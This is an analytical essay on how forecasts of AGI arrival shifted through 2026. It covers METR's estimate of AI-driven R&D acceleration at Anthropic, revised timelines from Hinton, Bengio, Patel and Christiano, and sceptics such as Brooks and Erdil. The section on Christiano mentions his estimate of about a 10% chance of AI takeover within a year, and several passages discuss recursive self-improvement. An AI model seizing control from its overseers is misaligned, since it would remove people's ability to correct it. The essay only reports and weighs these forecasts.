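The lowest alternative, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration. METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure is lower across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. However, the earlier period was already fast, since it falls almost entirely within the quicker trend that began in 2024, so doubling its pace is more impressive than doubling the pace of 2020.

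METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That gives an AI contribution of about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast. METR thinks other factors probably had a larger role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

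Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would be such a big change. A company improves its models by using more computing power in training and by finding methods that get more out of the same amount. The two multiply, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the pace doubles to four units and computing power still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three, so researchers must improve them three times as fast.

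Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(researchers' labour × computing power for experiments)

Going three times as fast with no extra computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates the increase at roughly four to nine times, and perhaps ten once she allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff have informally put it at about twelve. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the report or see the unredacted version.

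The same arithmetic can be a reason for doubt. If the true acceleration is only 1.3 times and AI causes 80% of it, the labour increase is about 2.2 times, near the top of the range people gave METR in May for the change in the value of their work. Someone who finds a tenfold increase unbelievable could reasonably conclude that the real speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range. But Anthropic's staff use stronger models than the public does, so the May answers may not apply to them.

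The report's most serious weakness is that readers can't check the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. Cotra notes that the removed material includes METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause, so readers have to trust METR on the 80% figure. METR also acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

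A second limit is that the tests mostly consist of well-specified tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this limit from its opening summary, which reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Models could improve twice as fast on such tests while improving more slowly at messier work.

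Of any single piece of evidence, the report still has the strongest case for having changed forecasts. It moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts to 2027 less than three months after the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its timelines hadn't changed much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, with a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly.

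### Causes other than evidence

A change in who answered can't explain much of ESPAI's shift in 2023. The largest known difference among its respondents is an 11-year gap between the forecasts of people with first degrees from Asia and those of everyone else. That gap could have moved the survey's date by 11 years only if one group had completely replaced the other. The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from the same few people each time. Changes in who takes part could affect Metaculus more, because anyone can join when AGI is in the news.

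Shifting definitions also don't explain the survey results well, since ESPAI kept its wording the same. Sarma and colleagues found that forecast dates moved earlier under several definitions, though by very different amounts. They report that the expected wait on Metaculus, where each question's rules are fixed, fell from 50 years to five by 2025.

Definitions matter more in public debate, where people often compare forecasts of different events. Cotra's 2020 forecast was for transformative AI, while the most quoted date of November 2026 was for SAR, which concerns only AI research. Comparing 2050 with 2027 therefore exaggerates how far opinion moved. Mowshowitz warns that people use "timelines" for very different things, including the arrival of a capability, its effects on the physical world and the point after which people can no longer change course. Lifland's AGI forecasts are a fairer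 comparison because the milestone stays the same. They still moved from 2060 in 2021 to about mid-2033 in April 2026.

Investment is partly evidence about when AGI will arrive. If companies spend more on chips than a forecaster assumed, the computing power that AGI needs should become affordable sooner. Sarma and colleagues also treat investment as a signal, because investors are making informed bets with their own money. That argument can be circular, since investors put money into AI partly because they have heard that AGI is close, and forecasters who treat that money as a sign that AGI is close are counting the same opinion twice. The extra chips still add computing power, whatever the investors' reasons. Investment also gives many forecasters a financial interest in early dates.

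Predicting that AGI will arrive soon has also become much more respectable. In 2015 and 2016 prominent researchers could dismiss worries about superintelligence with a joke about Mars. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Researchers who privately thought AGI might be near therefore had less reason to hide it, and others who had never thought about the date could adopt the views of prominent figures.

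Fear of embarrassment probably had little effect on ESPAI, because AI Impacts publishes averages rather than individual answers. Copying is harder to rule out, because the 2023 statement came five months before that year's survey and many respondents had given little thought to the date. Copying may have happened again in 2026. People had a good reason to trust METR over the companies, which have an interest in sounding impressive, though Mowshowitz complained that people should have believed the companies months earlier. But some people may have found it easier to say 2027 once a respected outsider had made the case.

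All this weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that surveys, prediction markets and models are independent methods, so their agreement strengthens the case that AGI is closer than people thought. The people using these different methods read the same news and one another's forecasts, so a shared mistake can skew all three in the same direction.

### Reading causes from dates

The table sets the main shifts beside what happened in the same period.

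| Period | Main developments | What forecasts did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2019 to summer 2022 | Scaling laws, GPT-3 | Researchers' date for HLMI stayed near 2060 |
| Summer 2022 to October 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, public warnings | Researchers' date moved 12–13 years earlier |
| 2025 | Better reasoning models, early agents | Metaculus and the AI Futures Project moved later |
| August to November 2026 | Navier–Stokes proof, METR's report | The AI Futures Project moved to SAR in 2027 |

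ChatGPT can't have influenced the 2022 survey, which ended before its release, and nothing from 2024 or later can explain the 2047 date. The timing also makes it unlikely that scaling laws and GPT-3 were enough by themselves to move the typical researcher. None of this shows how good the evidence was. Most researchers ignored the scaling laws for two years, yet the laws turned out to be a better guide to what came next than the researchers' own dates.

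Surveys can't separate the effects of events that happened close together. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public warnings all came within six months of one another, and every 2023 respondent had lived through all of them, so there was no comparison group that had seen GPT-4 but missed the warnings. The same problem affects the autumn of 2026, when the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report came two months apart, but this time the forecasters said which had mattered more to them.

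An experiment could better show which evidence changes experts' timelines. AI Impacts already assigns its questions at random, so in the next ESPAI it could show one group of respondents a summary of METR's findings, another the mathematics results and a third neither, then ask all three when they expect AGI.

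## Researchers who changed their forecasts in public

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said they had come to expect advanced AI much sooner, mainly because of how well AI had learned to use language. In November 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers but isn't one, said they too expected it much sooner because of AI's results in mathematics and its growing part in AI research.

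| Who | Earlier view | Later view | Date of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton | 30 to 50 years or more | 5 to 20 years | Spring 2023 |
| Bengio | Decades or centuries | 5 to 20 years | Summer 2023 |
| Hofstadter | Too far away to worry about | Perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20 | Summer 2023 |
| Patel | At least most of a decade | By 2030 | 13 November 2026 |
| Christiano | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | About a one in three chance within a year | 16 November 2026 |

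They weren't all forecasting the same thing, and some of these changes are smaller than they look.

### Hinton

According to Futurism, Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that "until quite recently" he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 or less. Around the start of May, when he announced he was leaving Google, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even more. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives his new forecast as 5 to 20 years. He wrote on Twitter that week that he held it "without much confidence".

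News reports usually quote the May version of Hinton's old forecast, which makes the change look bigger. The March version, counted from 2023, gives a range of 2043 to 2073. Nearly all of that range is earlier than 2070, which in 2015 he had called the earliest likely date. Unless he misremembered his old forecast, he had already shortened his timeline considerably before the reversal he became famous for.

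Fortune (2023) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. One reason was what language models could do. He was struck, for example, that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny. The other was a comparison with the brain. MIT Sloan reports that he had long thought computer models less powerful than brains. But a brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he put the largest language models at a trillion at most. He reasoned that if GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person while having a hundredth of the connections, it might have a better way of learning.

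Digital systems can also share what they learn faster than people, who have to explain things to each other one sentence at a time. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model, give each one different data, and combine the resulting changes so that every copy benefits from all the data.

The argument about sharing is strong, but computers could already copy files in 2015, so it can't explain why he changed his mind in 2023. The argument about connections is weaker. GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it might contain more knowledge despite learning less from each page.

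Hinton has returned to the subject many times since.

| When | What he was predicting | Forecast | In calendar years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years | 2028–2043 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years | 2029–2044 |
| April 2025 | The same | "A good chance" of 10 years or less | By 2035 |
| May 2026 | AI better than the best mathematicians | Within a decade | By 2036 |
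| May 2026 | AI at Einstein's level | Probably within 20 years | By 2046 |

In calendar terms, the 2025 range was a year later than the 2023 range, because two years had passed and he had subtracted only one from each end. PPC Land nonetheless calls it a significant acceleration. The real change was that he now gave a good chance of ten years or less. He also said AI had developed faster than he expected, and he was particularly worried about agents, because they can act in the world as well as answer questions.

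Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* reports that he gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, so his range doesn't mean that he was nearly certain of AI in that time. If the chance were the same every year, the chance within ten years would be only 29%.

By May 2026 mathematics had become one of Hinton's main examples. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a talk he gave on the day that an AI proved a theorem of Paul Erdős's. Hinton argued that AI can keep improving at mathematics by inventing conjectures and testing them. He thought language models could do something similar without new data, because a model that reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another has found a mistake to learn from. It still has to work out which belief is wrong,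 which is easier in mathematics than in most subjects. Less than four months later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so his "within a decade" forecast already looks cautious.

In an October 2026 interview, summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton said he thought regulators and safety researchers might have only a year or two to prepare if AI kept improving quickly and began helping to build its successors. In June 2024 he had told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that the threat to humanity's existence was real but "longer term". Together these remarks suggest that he now expects AGI sooner, though neither gives a date for it.

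In the Edinburgh interview he also said that he left Google "because I was old" and took the opportunity to warn people. Fortune had reported that he resigned specifically to warn them. By his own account, his resignation isn't proof of how strongly he felt, though people sometimes treat it that way.

### Bengio and Hofstadter

Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that it might arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. In essays that summer he gave a range of 5 to 20 years with high confidence. Hinton gave the same range, but his may have left out half of the probability, whereas Bengio meant his to contain nearly all of it.

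Bengio changed his forecast mainly because of ChatGPT and then GPT-4. He hadn't expected machines to be able to pass for human in conversation so soon. He had also spent years arguing that neural networks lacked deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, and he now thought the remaining gap might be small. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and wrote that he wouldn't have signed it a year earlier.

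Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind within about a year. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* about asking GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. GPT-3 gave a date, which he took as a sign that it had no idea what it was talking about.

In a podcast interview in the summer of 2023, he said he had always thought computers could match people in principle, but the goal had seemed too distant to worry about. He now thought they might soon far surpass humanity. When he tried to say how soon, he wavered between five years, twenty years and having no idea. That isn't really a forecast, and he never gave a clear earlier date to compare it with.

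His reason was specific, though. He had believed that thinking required loops, but a language model produces each word by passing signals through its network in one direction, and he couldn't explain how a system without loops could write so well. Seeing a machine do what his theory had ruled out was a good reason to give up the theory. But it was weak evidence about the date, because there might be other obstacles that the theory never covered.

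### Patel

In a June 2025 post, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that trying to use AI in his own work had made his timelines longer (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He thought the main obstacle was that AI couldn't learn on the job. An employee learns your preferences over six months, but a language model retains nothing after a session ends. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes by 2028, and even odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years.

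In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and thinks it could do so as early as 2027. If "the better part of a decade" meant the early or middle 2030s, his 2030 date is about three to six years earlier than his previous forecast, a much smaller change than Hinton made in 2023.

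Patel still sees learning on the job as an unsolved problem for AI, but he now expects someone to solve it sooner. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still calls it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. He expects a solution sooner because, if AI takes over AI research, it can do many years' worth of research in one year, including research on how to learn.

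One of the writers of "AI 2027" had made nearly the same argument in a reply to the June 2025 post, writing that a breakthrough which felt as if it belonged in 2032 might come years earlier, once AI had automated coding and then research. Patel knew the argument for well over a year before he accepted its conclusion, which he did when he saw evidence that AI was speeding up research.

Besides METR's report, he cites figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Among the top 10% of OpenAI researchers by AI use, use of coding agents rose over the summer from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. The OpenAI figure is weaker evidence because it measures how much the researchers used AI, not how much they got done.

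### Christiano

Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave his latest forecast in a personal capacity.

Christiano's earlier forecast came from *Paul Christiano*, an October 2023 interview with Patel. Patel asked when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a star. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He warned that the numbers were six to nine months old and that the 40% estimate might predate GPT-4. When he worked through the reasoning aloud, he got about 60% by 2040.

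In November 2026, Paul Christiano told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies didn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover within that same year at closer to 10% than 1%.

Comparing 15% by 2030 with a third by late 2027 makes the change look enormous, but a Dyson sphere is a much harder target. Christiano said in 2023 that building one by 2030 would probably require human-level AI within three or four years, or by about 2027. So he was already giving human-level AI at least a 15% chance by then. In odds, the move from 15% to a third is

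(1/2) ÷ (15/85) ≈ 2.8

The evidence since 2023 would therefore need to be only about three times as likely in a world where powerful AI arrives by 2027 as in one where it doesn't. His view may have changed somewhat more or less than this suggests, because superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI and the new figure applies only if nobody slows down.

In 2023 he had given a 50% chance that AI would be smart enough to do most human work within about three years. He doubted that it would actually do the work so soon, because companies would first have to collect data and reorganise jobs around it. He also complained that there was no trend to extrapolate from a chatbot's abilities to automated research.

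There is now more evidence to extrapolate from. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture of the future is very close to the one he might have given in 2016. He was already worried about AI and has mainly changed his timeline.

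### Ng and Etzioni

By 2024, neither Andrew Ng nor Oren Etzioni had joined the researchers who publicly changed their forecasts. In an interview that year, Ng said that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can do was many decades away, perhaps longer. He hoped to see it in his lifetime but wasn't sure he would. He hadn't given a rough date for AGI before. His 2015 remark about hundreds of years concerned AI turning evil, so it doesn't conflict with this estimate.

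Etzioni told the New York Times in June 2023 that "hypothetical" was a polite word for talk of AI threatening humanity's existence. Like his 2016 remarks, this was about danger and gave no date for AGI. Both men spoke before the mathematical results of 2026, so their answers don't show what they think now.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

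The statement doesn't record when its signers expect AGI. The sentence about automation describes what companies believe, and "could be close" would fit either a 20% or a 90% chance within two years. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 could sign it, because the tools might take years to build. John Schulman, a signer and chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote of a "possible need" for coordination.

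It shows that many people inside the companies thought automated AI research was likely enough to justify preparing for it. But many of the 1,171 may have expected AGI soon when they took their jobs, so it doesn't show that all of them changed their minds.

The personal comments are more informative, although only 76 signers wrote one. Shengjia Zhao of Meta thinks the leading companies are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Stephanie Chan of Google writes that the speed of progress keeps surprising her, no matter how often she updates her predictions. A good forecaster should be surprised in both directions. If AI progress is always faster than expected, the next forecast should move further than the latest evidence seems to require.

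### Comparing the reasons

People who were surprised by neural networks' language ability had good reason to stop believing that the networks would never get far, but they had much less basis for choosing a new date. Hinton and Bengio both estimated 5 to 20 years, and neither calculated that range from a trend.

The argument that digital systems learn better than brains is mostly about what happens after AI reaches human level. If copies of a system can share everything they learn, AI probably won't stop at the level of a clever person. Someone could accept this argument and still not expect human-level AI until 2100.

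Patel's essay connects mathematics with AI's contribution to research, both of which bear more directly on the date. AI is better at settling well-defined questions than at coming up with new theories, and Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions. Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to, because they only want training methods that work, whereas mathematicians want to understand things. Trying thousands of ideas and keeping the successful ones would therefore be very valuable to a company.

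That is mostly right about what companies want. But testing a training method means training a model, which costs far more than checking a proof, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Evidence that AI is already speeding up research avoids this problem, because it measures the result. Its weakness is still that so much of it comes from Anthropic. The LessWrong writer invertedpassion (2026) adds in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that the company's upcoming stock market flotation gives it an interest in appearing to accelerate.

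### A biased sample

Famous researchers make news when they change their minds but usually not when they repeat themselves, so there would be a list of researchers who changed their forecasts even if most never had. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Views like his are easy to miss among the headlines of November 2026.

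Five researchers who changed their forecasts in public can't show what share of the field changed its mind, and they probably exaggerate how far the typical researcher moved. The midpoint of Hinton's forecast range fell from 40 years to 12.5 in 2023, a drop of 69%. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by 35% between 2022 and 2023, about half as much.

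Patel's timelines lengthened in 2025, and so did Daniel Kokotajlo's, partly because of a METR study which suggested that AI assistants were slowing experienced programmers down, as Rodriguez explains. Both later shortened their timelines.

The researchers who changed their forecasts also influence one another, so their revisions aren't independent evidence. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes how Hinton handed Christiano the microphone at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano appeared on Patel's podcast a few days later. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines when he heard that interview, and he says in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that it reinforced the change.

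However, selection doesn't make anyone's reasons worse. METR's estimate didn't become more or less reliable when Patel read it, and readers can judge it without knowing how many people it persuaded.

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, are a small group that avoids the selection problem, because a prize committee chose them before the reversals. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio announced that they expected human-level AI much sooner than they had before, and LeCun publicly disagreed with their warnings. None of the three researchers who had talked about hundreds of years, Brooks, Ng and Etzioni, had announced a similar reversal by the end of 2024.

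## Researchers who still expect decades or longer

Rodney Brooks, who in 2019 gave 2300 as his date for AGI, still expects it to take about 300 years. Few others with long timelines expect it to take nearly that long. Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, and several well-known sceptics dispute the idea of AGI, or its economic effects, without giving a date. Their best arguments are that proofs and test scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do ordinary work, that physical and economic limits will slow AI down, and that AI can't keep speeding up its own development.

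### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He labelled the most distant ones "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

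Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". This is a fair assessment of his hardware predictions. He had said that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and some people took offence at his pessimism, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He had also said that driverless taxis wouldn't serve 50 big American cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

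However, a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something arrives early. If it arrived a hundred years after the date Brooks gave, he could still mark himself correct. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in July 2026, Brooks says he now thinks his dates for people living on Mars were "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them "not wrong" in the 2030s. His good record shows that he was right to doubt other people's early dates, but not that his own late date for AGI is right.

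Brooks grades his software predictions more generously. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. But language models are deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as built on the same sort of network with many more layers. He had also predicted that the popular press would be running stories about the end of the deep learning era by 2020, the year deep learning produced GPT-3.

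In July he marked seven more predictions ahead of time, which left 19 open, none with a date before 2030. These are the main ones about AI and robots:

| Prediction | Brooks's date |
| --- | --- |
| Dexterous robot hands become generally available | 2030 to 2040 |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 at the earliest |
| An affordable robot that can get around almost any American home | 2035 at the earliest |
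| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 at the earliest |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

Nearly everything on this list requires a body. An AI could do every office job without being as faithful as a dog, so even a perfect score on the list would be little evidence of when AGI will arrive.

### The 300-year forecast

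The most recent sign that Brooks still holds his AGI forecast is a New York Times profile by Fernholz from late 2025. *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics* reports that Brooks plans to write a book about why humans won't create intelligence artificially for another 300 years. Taken literally, that moves his date from 2300 to about 2325, but 300 is more likely a round number, and the wording is Fernholz's. Neither of Brooks's two essays from the summer of 2026 gives a date for AGI, and both came out before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

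Brooks argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that people predict badly because they confuse processes that run at different speeds. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can spread in months. Widespread use takes 20 years or more even for software, and reshaping the world's economy takes over 50.

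A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that the only reason to believe it was a wish to be special. That isn't much of an answer, because it addresses the reader's motives rather than the evidence. Brooks's essay describes a "gold rush" after an idea starts working, when major improvements arrive about every six months. AI seems to be in one now, and the essay doesn't show how far it will go.

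The essay also doesn't support a wait of 300 years. Deployment and economic change come after AGI exists, so only research time affects when it arrives. At 10 to 20 years per idea, a 300-year wait would require 15 to 30 new ideas that could only be found one after another. It would also require that AI not help find any of them. Brooks doesn't argue for either condition.

### Erdil's forecast

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more detailed case and gives a much earlier date. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, or roughly 2045. Erdil's earlier interview with Patel has a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

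His expected wait therefore fell from about 20 years to about 13 in nineteen months. His view may have shifted more than that, because "full automation" would normally include physical work, while the 2025 forecast covered only jobs that people can do remotely.

When he and Daniel Kokotajlo spoke to Patel that month, Erdil said their main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, computing power stays fixed and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI finds ways to use both more efficiently, which produces still better AI. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it runs out, and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

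Erdil's two forecasts together imply an uneven curve. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If full automation would soon follow, that is about a 10% chance each year until then. For the total to reach 50% by the middle of 2040, the later yearly chance, *p*, has to satisfy

0.8 × (1 − *p*)^11.5 = 0.5

which makes *p* about 4%. In other words, Erdil thinks that either the loop will start soon or the wait will probably be long.

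Erdil's forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's than the label "sceptic" suggests. Someone with a 300-year median and a constant yearly chance would give AGI about a 0.5% chance of arriving before 2029. Erdil gives it 20%, and Kokotajlo just over 50%. In odds, Erdil's figure is about fifty times higher than the 0.5% figure, while Kokotajlo's is only about four times higher than Erdil's. Patel reports that the two men agreed that the gap wasn't huge and that either probability was high enough for society to need a proper plan.

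### LeCun, Marcus, and Narayanan and Kapoor

Yann LeCun's latest statement is about whether AGI is a useful idea. In the abstract of a 2026 paper, which appears in New Savanna's *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026), LeCun and three co-authors ask whether humans are truly general and call AGI "a flawed concept to describe the future of AI". The paper's title says that AI must embrace specialisation. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect specialised machines to outperform people at almost every job by 2035. In October 2024 TechCrunch reported that LeCun thought human-level AI might be ten years away, which is not a long timeline by the standards of this debate.

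Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on their own and need to work with programs that handle explicit rules and symbols. He has judged poorly what neural networks could soon do, as his dismissal of Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics showed. His broader argument has held up better, because a neural network can now propose a proof and have it tested by a proof checker, a program of the kind he wanted that applies strict logical rules. But since this combination already works, the need for it is no longer a good reason to expect a long wait for AGI.

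In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that its economic effects will take decades, because organisations change more slowly than inventions do. Narayanan repeated the argument in 2026. Because the argument is about economic effects, it could still be right even if a company built AGI in 2028.

### The AAAI panel's survey

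In March 2025, AAAI, the association whose fellows Oren Etzioni had polled in 2016, published a panel's report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people the panel surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question was about a method and had no date, so this figure does not show that experts think AGI is far away, although people sometimes quote it as evidence of that. Suppose a respondent saw a 10% chance that scaling alone would produce AGI by 2035 and a 60% chance that some new idea would produce it by then. That person would belong to the 76% and would also think AGI was 70% likely within about ten years.

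Dwarkesh Patel's 2030 forecast is similar, because it relies on AI helping to invent a way for models to learn on the job.

The phrase "current approaches" has also become harder to interpret. Since the report came out, companies have made large gains by training models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and by running them as agents. Respondents could disagree about whether that is more scaling or a new method. AI has also solved two Millennium Prize problems and, by METR's estimate, helped roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic. These results would probably lower the 76% if AAAI asked again, but the question is still open because no approach has yet produced AGI.

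### Whether proofs stand for ordinary work

Brooks thinks language models lack any connection to the truth. In an interview for Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, he said the models produce words that go together but are "bullshitters until we can ground them in reality". He therefore expected people to remain in the loop.

Proof checkers provide grounding in mathematics by rejecting any step that doesn't follow. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Video editors have no comparable program for checking whether a cut is funny.

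This fits one of Brooks's predictions well. In January 2026 he wrote that the most important work on language models over the next ten years would be on mechanisms to keep them "boxed in", and that coding assistants, a narrow use, had made real progress. A proof checker is one such mechanism. But the results also show how much a model can do within that constraint, which should surprise someone who expects 300 more years.

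Both sides accept that AI's abilities are very uneven. A reader who used AI at work every day told Patel that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he argues that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and that if AI research fit that much progress into a single year, the next systems would improve at ordinary work too.

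That is a reasonable argument about direction, but it doesn't show that one such jump would be enough. A sceptic should change their mind if an AI took an office job that nobody had trained it for, improved over several months as a new employee does, and no longer needed anyone to check its work. Erdil thinks AI will take a smaller step in 2027, by becoming able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop. How quickly it learns would matter more than whether it wins, since people can pick up an unfamiliar game in an afternoon. If AI is still proving great theorems in 2029 but can't edit a video, people who predict early dates should move them later.

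### Whether physical and economic limits bind

George Hotz, a programmer whose company sells driver-assistance hardware, argues from experience that more intelligence doesn't remove the physical delays in making and shipping hardware. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he points out that suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after 20 minutes and a chip takes three months to make. Cheap shipping from China takes three weeks, and "Claude chanting by the engine won't make the boat move faster".

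Brooks's best recent example of driverless cars still depending on people is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. He explains that Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day and sent far more requests than the staff could handle, so cars blocked junctions while they waited.

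Robots may be improving faster than his list suggests. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. But folding laundry is much easier than lifting a frail person out of bed, and Brooks says no one has convincingly shown a robot doing any of the main tasks in physical elder care.

He also gives a good example of slow change in software, the internet's move to a new system of addresses called IPv6. It was supposed to happen between 2001 and 2003, but as he told Newsweek, more than half of internet traffic still used the old system in 2024. IPv6 is an unusually hard case, though, because a company gets little benefit from switching until others have switched too, whereas a company that gives its programmers a better AI benefits straight away.

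Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms wouldn't delay AGI much, because the companies building it are also the first to use it. Physical constraints would delay it mainly because the chips researchers need for experiments take months to make and install.

Brooks should reconsider if a robot that can handle the steps and clutter in almost any home goes on sale before 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor should reconsider if an industry's output per worker multiplies within two or three years. Neither development would be needed to show that AGI existed.

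### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Erdil told Patel that the evidence so far isn't enough to make a software-only singularity likely. The figures give him some support. Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace, or a little over four doublings. METR has found about one doubling, at a company whose computing power was growing, while a software-only loop has to continue without that growth.

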